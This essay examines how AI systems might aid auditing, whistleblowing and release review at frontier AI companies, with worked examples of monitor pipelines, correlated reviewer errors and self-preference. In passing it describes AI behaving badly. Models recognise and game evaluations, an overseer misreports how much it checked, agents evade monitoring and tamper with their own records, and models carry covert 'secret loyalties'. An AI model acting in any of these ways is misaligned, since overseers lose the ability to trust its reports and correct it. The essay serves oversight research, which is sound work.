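# Can AI tools strengthen auditing, whistleblowing and decision review inside AI companies?

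## The oversight roles in an AI company and what AI tools might add

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large AI models and largely judge for themselves when a model is safe enough to use or sell. Some people inside these companies have oversight roles, which means they examine what others in the organisation do and can raise problems or act on them. Auditors and members of committees that review important decisions have such roles. An employee who reports wrongdoing also takes one on, usually without having planned to. AI systems can now read code, search records and draft reports, so some writers propose giving them a share of this work. An AI overseer is an AI system that examines the work of people or other AI systems. What it could add depends on what the human roles are for and what they lack.

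### One release decision, three roles

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in a month. Its safety framework is a published policy that sets what the company may do with a model based on how dangerous the model is. The policy requires a team to test first whether the model could, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The team reports that the model is below the policy's danger threshold. Everyone at the company knows that delaying the launch would cost a lot of money.

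That last fact is the reason for having overseers. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, looked at the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then had, all of which committed the companies to pausing if safety measures fell short of a model's capabilities. Because a pause is so expensive, he argues, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the measures are adequate and may end up ticking boxes.

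The auditor checks the company's claims about the model, including the test report. Schuett lists four ways a test report could mislead. The team may never have tested for some capability. A laboratory result may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the world. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they may unknowingly play down a worrying result. Finally, most tests record what a model does but not why, so a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. An alignment audit addresses this last problem by investigating whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developer did not intend or disclose.

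Now suppose the team skipped one of the required tests because it ran out of time, and the report glosses over the omission. An auditor might find the gap by going through the records, but an engineer on the team already knows about it and has to decide whether to speak and to whom. Schuett gives a harsher example, in which an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead, who wants to release it anyway, threatens to fire her if she speaks up. People in this position often keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues or fear of retaliation. An engineer who does report the problem, inside or outside the company, is a whistleblower.

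The panel decides whether the release should go ahead. Decision review is the independent examination of an important decision, such as training or releasing a model, before it takes effect. The panel reads the test report, the auditor's findings and, if it has received it, the engineer's complaint. It can then let the launch proceed, attach conditions or send the team back to run the missing test. A company's board of directors can do some of this work. According to Schuett, OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the board a role in certain decisions and the power to overrule senior management.

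### What an overseer needs

All of these people can fail for ordinary reasons. An auditor who receives only the finished report can check little more than whether its conclusions follow from its tables. To discover the skipped test, the auditor needs the raw logs, the model itself and the chance to question the team. Schuett recommends that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and review documents for this purpose. The panel is in a weaker position because it mostly sees what others choose to show it.

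Auditors who have access also need the skill to interpret what they find. Schuett thinks that few candidates know both AI and auditing, and he suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Time is also scarce, because a company in a hurry to release a model has a motive to rush its auditors. Schuett guesses that a proper internal audit of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods and might have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

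Overseers also need to be independent. A reviewer whose bonus or promotion depends on the launch is a poor judge of whether to launch. Even without such a stake, overseers can be captured, meaning they come to serve the interests of the people they should be checking.

The last requirement is that somebody must be obliged to respond. The engineer can have the evidence, the expertise and the courage to report a problem and still achieve nothing if the manager who receives her message is free to ignore it. Whistleblower law creates some duties to respond, and a company can also create them through its own rules. For the panel, the equivalent is the authority to stop a release, or at least to make the chief executive answer its objections in writing.

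These needs conflict. An outsider is more independent than an employee but usually sees and understands less of how the company works. An employee who knows every system also has friends on the team and a salary to protect. No single role meets every need well, which is a fair argument for having several.

### What an internal audit team does

Other industries have a standard arrangement for this problem, called internal audit. In corporate governance, the term means a permanent team that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work, and that reports to the board of directors instead of to senior management.

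Schuett explains internal audit's place with the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product, and they have primary responsibility for managing its risks. The second line is specialists, in compliance or security for example, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the core business and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. In the release case, the developers would be the first line, and a risk team that sets the danger thresholds would be part of the second. Internal audit would check whether the thresholds make sense and whether anyone applied them.

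Internal audit reports to the board so that the board can check what it hears from executives. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think they want to hear. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk while the executives, who act on its behalf, hold the information. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's report.

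Schuett's cautionary example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors soon had to leave too. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Since many details were not public, Schuett does not claim that an audit team would have changed the outcome.

The engineer could also take her story to an internal audit team. The team is independent of her managers, so she has more reason to trust it than to trust another department. It is also part of the company, so she can show it confidential material without leaking anything, which matters when the material would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The team could then put the case to the board. Schuett concedes that internal auditors do not typically receive such reports.

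He also concedes that internal audit adds friction, that its value depends heavily on who does it, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, so he wants external auditors as well. But more checking isn't always better. If several groups report to the board without coordinating, the directors can tire of the reports while the groups still leave gaps in what they check.

Schuett cites studies from outside AI that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. As far as he could tell from public information, no AI developer had an internal audit team when he wrote, so there was no comparable evidence for AI developers.

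### Three uses of AI

Human overseers can use AI systems as tools. The auditor asks a model to search thousands of pages of test logs for required tests that have no matching result. The engineer uses one to find out which clause of the safety framework the omission breaches. The panel asks one to write the best case against the release. In each case, a person chooses the question and is responsible for the conclusion. Schuett notes that companies in other industries already use AI to support internal audit. The obvious danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

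A company can go further and let an AI system do the checking and report to a human. An AI system that performs all or part of an alignment audit by itself is called an auditing agent. The closest practice in daily use is monitoring. Anthropic has automated monitors that review what its AI agents do. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of these monitors flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human. The human reviewers judge only the cases that the machines pass on, so they never see what a monitor missed, and they would soon run out of time if it sent them many false alarms.

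In both of these uses somebody has asked for the check, but an AI system might also raise a concern unasked. Suppose the company has assigned an agent to assemble the documents for the release, and the agent finds an empty folder where the results of the skipped test should be. It could finish the paperwork without mentioning the gap, tell the person who assigned the task, or alert the audit team. Its position is more like the engineer's than the auditor's, and the company faces the same questions about who should receive the report and what they must do with it. With an agent, the company must also decide beforehand whether it wants its software to raise such concerns at all.

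### How much of the work AI already does

These uses matter more as AI systems do more of the work that needs checking. At Anthropic, which publishes the most detailed figures, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). This share doesn't measure who decided what to build.

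A second figure comes closer to that. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. According to Mint, the company uses "leads" to mean that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The figure calls for some caution because Anthropic built the index from its own internal records and no standard method exists for such measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work also carries a risk.

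In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its human staff for the first time, and by August the agents that employees direct individually were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the company's workplace study, reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Human attention is now the scarce resource, and if the output to be checked grows faster than the attention available to check it, the company will have an oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight it needs and the oversight it achieves.

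### Why outsiders see so little of it

Most of this activity takes place before any release. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The incentives to hold a model back may grow, because a company that can use it to do the work of scarce researchers gains an advantage over competitors, and keeps that advantage longer if they cannot buy access to the same model.

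This changes the release case, because by the time the panel meets, the model may already have spent months writing the company's code, possibly with fewer restrictions than customers would get. AI companies experiment, for example, with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues also think it plausible that a company will let its internal systems change code, run experiments and review the company's own code base, perhaps including its safety mechanisms. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative because public information is lacking. They propose, among other measures, an oversight board for internal deployment decisions, so that review would begin when employees or other AI systems first get access to a model.

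Chan and colleagues find that existing legal reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or fail to specify what companies must report. They warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside noticing. Some companies volunteer information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI-led research, the oversight of the company's agents and its use of computing power. In it, the company also announced that it would bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's.

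In a separate review, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing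 them could have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

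## The argument for putting a large AI workforce to work on oversight

Anthropic's agents already write most of the company's code. Other agents could read that code, along with the test reports, the logs and the minutes of the meetings that approved them. Several writers propose that AI companies, or their overseers, use AI labour this way on a very large scale.

1. Expert-level AI labour will become plentiful.
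2. Much oversight fails because there is too little skilled labour to do it.
3. Someone can direct the new labour at oversight.
4. Therefore oversight can improve.

The conclusion is only that oversight can improve, not that it will. To predict that it will, one would also have to assume that the need for oversight won't outgrow the supply, and that AI overseers are competent and honest enough to rely on. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem and add that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

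### How large the workforce could be

An estimate in the same paper makes the proposal look feasible. Chan and colleagues suppose that AI systems reach expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. One leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now.

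Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that models can generate in a day by the number equivalent to a researcher's working day. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They take the figure for a working day from an earlier set of AI research tasks, on which models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours.

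10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

Nobody knows the second number well, so they allow it to be ten times larger or smaller. That gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to the low end of that range.

The estimate assumes that the models are experts, because a model that writes for eight hours has not necessarily done eight hours of an expert's work. Models are not yet experts at everything. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The estimate depends just as much on the computing power needed for each token. If an expert-level system needed ten times as much, the low estimate would fall to 200,000. The calculation also gives all of the company's capacity to research and leaves none for paying customers.

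Headcounts can mislead too. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Some oversight avoids this problem because it is easy to divide. For example, a company can give a hundred thousand transcripts to a hundred thousand readers. It is harder to divide the work of deciding whether the whole case for releasing a model is sound.

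Even so, the proposal needs only a small fraction of the estimated workforce. One per cent of the 2 million would do the work of 20,000 researchers. Estimates of when that workforce might arrive are extrapolations. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

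### What extra labour can find

Adding AI labour helps oversight only if a shortage of labour is the problem. Anthropic has published two results on whether it is, one for and one against.

The favourable result concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to find them through bug bounties, and it set itself the goal of building an internal method that would do at least as well as all the hundreds of participants combined. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has met or dropped, the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while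 the bounties took weeks to months.

Anthropic was evaluating its own work, and it has yet to publish the fuller account it promises. Jailbreak hunting also suits AI unusually well because it is easier to score than most audit questions. An attempt either gets past the safeguard or it doesn't, so a system can make many attempts and learn from each.

In the less favourable case, Anthropic checked a sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It designed the check to catch glaring conflicts that Claude itself could detect. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later re-run on a sample also flagged nothing. There may have been nothing left to find, or the check and the existing reviews may have missed the same faults,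 as reviewers with correlated errors tend to do. The published account doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way the extra check added very little.

The premise about scarce labour seems right for one common kind of oversight, in which the overseer knows what to look for but has too much material to search, such as an auditor with the raw logs of a model's tests. If a review panel has received only the finished report, even many more readers would add little.

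### Who would direct the labour

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in detail how AI labour might be redirected. She imagines the world learning that AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might then take a year or two, or even six months. At that point, she argues, society should move as much AI labour as it can from building better AI to protecting people from the next generation of it.

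Her list of protective work extends beyond oversight to research on keeping AI systems honest and steerable, repairs to vulnerable software, defences against pathogens, and tools for negotiation. The general idea has precedents, such as cars, which made drive-by shootings possible but which the police also use.

Cotra also presents shifting AI labour to protective work as an alternative to an all-or-nothing pause. By default, she says, almost all AI labour would go into making more and better AI, while a full pause would cut that share to zero. A company or government could choose any share in between. She would still prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one, and she sees protective work as a major use of the extra time.

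Cotra says the plan requires a period of at least six months or so in which AI systems are already very useful for safety work but not yet uncontrollable, and people must recognize that they are in it. The systems must also be good at something besides AI research. Cotra expects them to do best at tasks that resemble machine-learning research or give quick feedback, and worse at policy design, negotiation or moral philosophy. If she is right, AI that can audit training code would arrive well before AI that a panel could trust for advice on whether to release a model.

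She doubts, however, that companies will carry the plan out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that AI systems will play a growing part in their safety work, but at the time of the interview she saw no numerical commitments on how much AI labour would go to it. The companies will also be under great pressure to stay ahead of each other. She guesses that if a company had the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, perhaps 100 (0.1%) would work on safety. That might be more than the company's human safety staff, but it would be small compared with the pace of everything else. She thinks the plan is more likely to fail this way than because the technical problem proves too hard.

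Cotra also sees problems with a government requiring a minimum share for safety research. Someone would have to decide what counts as safety research and ask team leaders what they are working on, and very few regulators have the technical knowledge to do that. If the companies instead agreed among themselves to reserve half their computing power, they would probably run into competition law. She would prefer them to raise the share gradually as their systems improve, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. She would also like them to report how they divide staff time and AI use between safety and capabilities.

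Groups outside the AI companies could also direct this labour. Cotra suggests that Open Philanthropy, which at the time spent over 80% of its grant money on salaries, might one day spend most of that money on AI labour. But a company far ahead of its rivals may keep its best model to itself, or charge a price that reflects what it could earn by using the same chips for its own research. Cotra expects outsiders to be able to buy good AI labour when rapid automation begins, but is unsure how long that would last.

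### Employees, auditors, the public or the company

That possibility is one reason to settle early who else gets the tools. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. They recommend that a company share its AI research capabilities with its employees and auditors. They worry about secret loyalties, meaning that someone could covertly train a model to serve a particular person or group. If only one executive controls the best AI systems for research, that executive can hide such a loyalty more skillfully than anyone else can search for it. Auditors with equally good systems would have a better chance of finding it.

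They also want companies to log how their own people use AI and to review the logs. Models can refuse a plainly harmful request, but some misuse consists of steps that each look legitimate, and the pattern may appear only over many sessions. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole sequence and know something about the user's job. Searching for weaknesses in the company's security may be part of an engineer's job, but a reviewer should ask why someone on an unrelated team is doing it. Reading months of logs with that much context is tedious and requires skill, so it is a natural use for cheap, expert AI labour.

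The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, would let anyone do the scrutinising. Its *AI 2040* sets out what the group thinks governments should do, and has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, proposes that companies do nearly all AI research in data centres whose records are open to inspection. The records would include code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, but the weights, the numbers that make up a model, would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time inside a centre and have an AI system search the records and write a report.

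Part of the group's case is about labour. A company or country that wanted to break the rules might outwit a few overstretched government auditors, but it would find it much harder to predict every analysis that the public might run on the same logs. However, rivals and secret projects would also learn from the records. The group very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, against 47% if auditors worked inside a security boundary and published redacted reports. It accepts the extra leakage because it fears poor regulation more than covert projects.

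Anthropic's version would operate entirely within the company. Its Roadmap includes a goal of moving toward "eyes on everything" by January 1, 2027. The company wants central records of all its critical AI development, and AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Of these proposals, this one is the closest to being built, but its overseers would also depend the most on the organisation they oversee. It is still a goal, and Anthropic notes that its goals may change.

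### The oversight gap

A company that commits a good share of its AI labour to oversight may still end up less well overseen than before, because the same technology gives it more to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of this problem.

They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight achieved. It is calculated from achieved oversight rather than capacity because a company can have excellent tools but not use them, due to cost or negligence.

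A company can do more oversight than before and still have a larger gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it does. In an invented example, a company needs 100 hours of expert review a week and does 60, so the gap is 40 hours. AI then triples the company's output, which raises the need for review to 300 hours. AI reviewers raise the amount of review done to 200 hours. That is more than three times as much as before, but the gap has grown to 100 hours.

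Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review it. AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor AI systems continuously, which would be impractical with employees and unacceptable to them. AI tools may do some oversight better or more cheaply than people do. If the systems make fewer mistakes than human researchers, reviewers also have fewer to catch.

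Automation can also widen the oversight gap. AI systems may make more mistakes than people, or mistakes that are harder to spot, and their results may rest on mathematics that no one on staff understands. They also work faster, so there are more experiments and decisions to review each day. If progress speeds up, each decision has higher stakes and leaves less time for thought. A company may respond to automation by employing fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to notice when something is wrong. If the staff shrinks enough, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities.

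Several of these effects stem from the same change but work in opposite directions. For example, automation frees up researchers' time, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers might spend it on advancing capabilities, which would increase the demand for oversight. Their model doesn't quantify the effects, so it can't show which are stronger. When they published it in March 2026, there was little data even on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They suggest that companies look back at how well their oversight worked, which they rank as the most laborious of their proposed ways to measure oversight. Their less laborious suggestions include tracking how researchers divide their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

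### Why cheap checking still needs people

An invented example shows where AI labour could relieve the shortage of human attention, and how easily that benefit disappears. A company's AI agents take 100,000 logged actions in a week, and 10 of those actions break its rules. An AI monitor reads the whole log, catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the actions that followed the rules.

Even with those low error rates, the monitor produces 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, because breaches are so rare. The company's staff have time to check 100 flags. If they pick at random, they will find about one breach.

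Now the company adds a second AI pass that investigates each flag before a person sees it. This pass keeps 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Breaches | Actions in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Kept by the second pass | about 8 | about 50 | about 58 |

The staff can check all 58 and will find about 8 of the 10 breaches. The second pass improves the result by discarding 950 false alarms, with no added reviewers, even though it also discards one of the breaches that the monitor had caught.

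A large workforce would be most useful in the second pass. The monitor reads everything, so it has to use little compute on each item, but the second pass handles only about a thousand cases and can be thorough. If an AI system did the equivalent of a researcher's full day of work on each case, the second pass would occupy the equivalent of 1,000 researchers for a day, or 0.05% of the lowest workforce estimate.

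The result depends heavily on the second pass rejecting the monitor's false flags. If both systems flag the same innocent actions, the second might keep half of the false flags instead of 5%. About 508 flags would then reach the staff, who could check 100 and would find between one and two breaches, so nearly all of the gain would be lost.

Growth in the number of actions has a similar effect. If the agents take a million actions a week, 100 of them breaches, and the error rates stay as they were in the table, the second pass sends on about 581 flags, of which 81 are true. The same staff, still checking 100 flags, find about 14 of the 100 breaches. To do as well as before, the company would have to add staff, make the second pass more selective, or let the AI system act on some flags by itself. Cotra makes the general point that if people check everything, they hold up the work, and if they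 don't, they hand the AI systems a great deal of power.

### Access, authority and will

The main objection to the proposal is that access to evidence, authority to act and the will to know the answer are all scarcer in oversight than skilled labour.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by the METR staff member who had just led work on its *Frontier Risk Report*, describes how limited METR's access to AI companies was. The report assessed the risk that these companies lose control of their systems, and METR had to ask questions whose connection to that risk was immediately obvious. It could ask whether a model had a particular worrying design, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a problem it hadn't already thought of. A friend of the writer compared this to auditing a building's security without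 the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it.

A million AI analysts would have had the same questionnaire to read. But the essay also gives the proposal some support, because having more people think about the problem helped once access was no longer the limit. When METR could talk to a wider range of people, those people raised many considerations and ways of framing the problem that were new to METR.

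Cotra's guess of 100 workers in 100,000 is about what a company would be willing to prioritise, and it assumes that labour is abundant. A company that wanted better oversight could already move some of its researchers to it.

A company's willingness to accept oversight and give reviewers access depends partly on how much time and money oversight takes. Review slows research, and executives who resist it can usually cite the delay. Forethought argues that companies are more likely to adopt efficient safeguards, and to keep them under pressure, because removing a measure that takes few resources is harder to justify. If an AI system can review a change in minutes, lack of time is no longer a good reason to skip the review.

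AI labour might also ease the limit on access. Companies restrict what outsiders see partly to protect secrets, which a human auditor would remember after leaving. An AI reader could work inside the company's systems, examine everything, and send out only a short answer. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* relies on a mechanism of this kind, and caps what leaves the data centre at about one megabyte a second so that nobody can smuggle out the weights. Under such an arrangement, METR could ask its open-ended questions. The company would still have to give the AI reader access, and outsiders would need reasons to trust a system that runs on the company's own machines.

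This reply works well for companies that would accept more scrutiny if it cost less, but it is much weaker for a company whose leaders would rather not know what scrutiny would find. Forethought concedes that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, though removing them would be more conspicuous if they were cheap and well justified.

The reply offers almost no solution when reviewers lack authority. Faster checking can help a review panel recognize sooner that a launch is a mistake, but it doesn't give the panel the power to delay the launch.

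## What must be true before an AI overseer can be trusted

Relying on an AI overseer means acting on its output without redoing the work. Whether that is sensible depends on the task. A company could have good reason to rely on a system to look for missing test results without having any reason to rely on its opinion of a release.

An AI overseer must meet seven conditions before it can be trusted with a given task. It must be competent at the task and report honestly on what it did. It must have no hidden objective, and its errors must differ from those of the system it oversees. It must also resist persuasion by the people and systems it reviews, protect confidential material, and leave records that a human can check.

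### Competence and honest reporting

In the release case, the overseer must be competent enough to compare the safety framework's list of tests with the logs and notice the skipped test. If it misses the omission and approves the report, the panel becomes more confident in an incorrect report. General ability is a poor guide to this competence, because a model that writes excellent code may not know what a well-run pathogen test looks like.

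A company can measure an AI overseer's competence by testing it on old cases of the same kind with known answers, and counting both missed faults and false alarms. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did this on a small scale for the AI judge in their experiment. They labelled 50 conversations by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 45. The other five were all false alarms, so they knew the judge's counts ran slightly high.

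An AI overseer's own knowledge limits how well it can judge other systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. An overseer that is less able than the system it reviews may therefore approve mistakes it shares with that system and reject correct work.

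A competent overseer can still give a false account of its work. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of today's AI systems. An overseer given 10,000 pages of logs might read 3,000 and report that everything is in order, and its report would look the same as if it had read them all. One test is to compare the report with an automatic record of which files the system opened. Another is to include a corrupted file and see whether the overseer reports being unable to read it.

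Such tests are most informative when the overseer cannot tell them from ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish the models a company uses from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

### Persuasion, confidences and records

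An auditor who notices the missing test will ask the team about it, and the team will offer an explanation that may be true. The overseer has to judge that explanation on its evidence, not on how fluent or insistent it is. Otherwise, the team can talk it out of any finding. To test this, a company could show the overseer the same faulty records with and without convincing but false explanations, and compare how often it flags the faults. The company should also try true explanations, because an overseer that rejected every explanation would pass the first test but be useless. There is little direct evidence on how well AI overseers resist persuasion, though human reviewers do have this weakness when an AI system argues with them.

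The more an overseer can read, the more discretion it needs. An overseer that reads everything will come across trade secrets, dangerous technical details and an engineer's complaint about her manager. If it leaks them, the company will restrict its access and employees will stop confiding in it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that represent someone against an opponent who could exploit what they reveal, and it treats each disclosure as irreversible harm. The trained agents in that study leaked less and better served the people they represented, but withholding information indiscriminately made agents less useful. An overseer also has to share some information while protecting the rest, for example when it tells the panel that a test was skipped without revealing who reported it. To test its discretion, a company could plant invented secrets in the records, have people with different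 clearances question the overseer, and check which secrets it reveals.

Finally, a person needs to be able to check the overseer's work. A useful finding cites the file, the missing result and the rule that required it. Without such records, a reviewer cannot tell a real problem from one the overseer made up, and an investigator cannot later work out why the overseer approved something. To test this, a company can ask someone to check a report without AI help and count how many of its findings they can confirm or refute in an afternoon. Neither the overseer nor the systems it reviews should be able to edit these records, because AI agents have already tried to evade monitoring and tamper with records of their own actions.

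### The mathematics of shared mistakes

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *p* of faults. For every fault, score a reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the share of faults that both miss, minus *p*². The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, so

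share that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. The second reviewer catches the rest, which comes to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Correlation therefore reduces the value of a second reviewer in direct proportion. With *p* = 0.2:

| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
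|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A company that can afford only one improvement can use the formula to choose between adding a second reviewer and replacing its current one with a better one. If the replacement would miss only 10% of faults, adding a second reviewer as good as the current one is better only if *r* is below 0.375.

Two reviewers with nothing in common can still have correlated errors, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and never missed, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all faults, and both miss the same 8%, a correlation of *r* = 0.25. Human reviewers also find some faults harder than others, so zero correlation is an unrealistic standard for AI reviewers.

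### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as accuracy rises, using a different measure. If the trend holds, better overseers will be more likely to make the same mistakes as other models when they are wrong.

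Those percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas *r* measures how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Two other results come closer to measuring *r*. When Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the errors of a typical pair from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 568 forecasts, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. At *r* = 0.77, the average for the three models, a second reviewer that misses 20% of faults would catch only about 18% of those the first one missed.

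That is probably too pessimistic. Both studies measure errors against a single human rating or a single outcome. If the human misjudged a résumé, every sensible model looks wrong in the same direction, and a surprising event has the same effect on forecasters. This raises the correlation between errors even for models that have nothing in common. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figure comes from earlier research.

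A company would do better to plant faults in its own records and measure *r* for the reviewers it plans to use. It could also borrow an idea from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which has each model answer every question five times and uses other models' wrong answers as a baseline. This helps to separate errors specific to two models from errors that most models make on a misleading question.

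Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An audit can follow up a concern that only one reviewer raises, because it doesn't need the panel to settle on one answer as an exam does. A company that investigates every flag would benefit when only one model is right, but it would also have to deal with false alarms from all 15.

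### Favouring one's own work

A model may also overrate work produced by itself or a closely related model, a tendency called self-preference. If a company uses the same model for its overseer and its coding agents, the overseer could let faults through. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, and the quality of the answers didn't explain the gap. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, compared judges with humans and unrelated models, and found that most judges favoured responses from their own model family.

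Other results are more mixed. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of self-preference in its panel of judges. A company therefore can't assume that its overseer has or lacks this bias.

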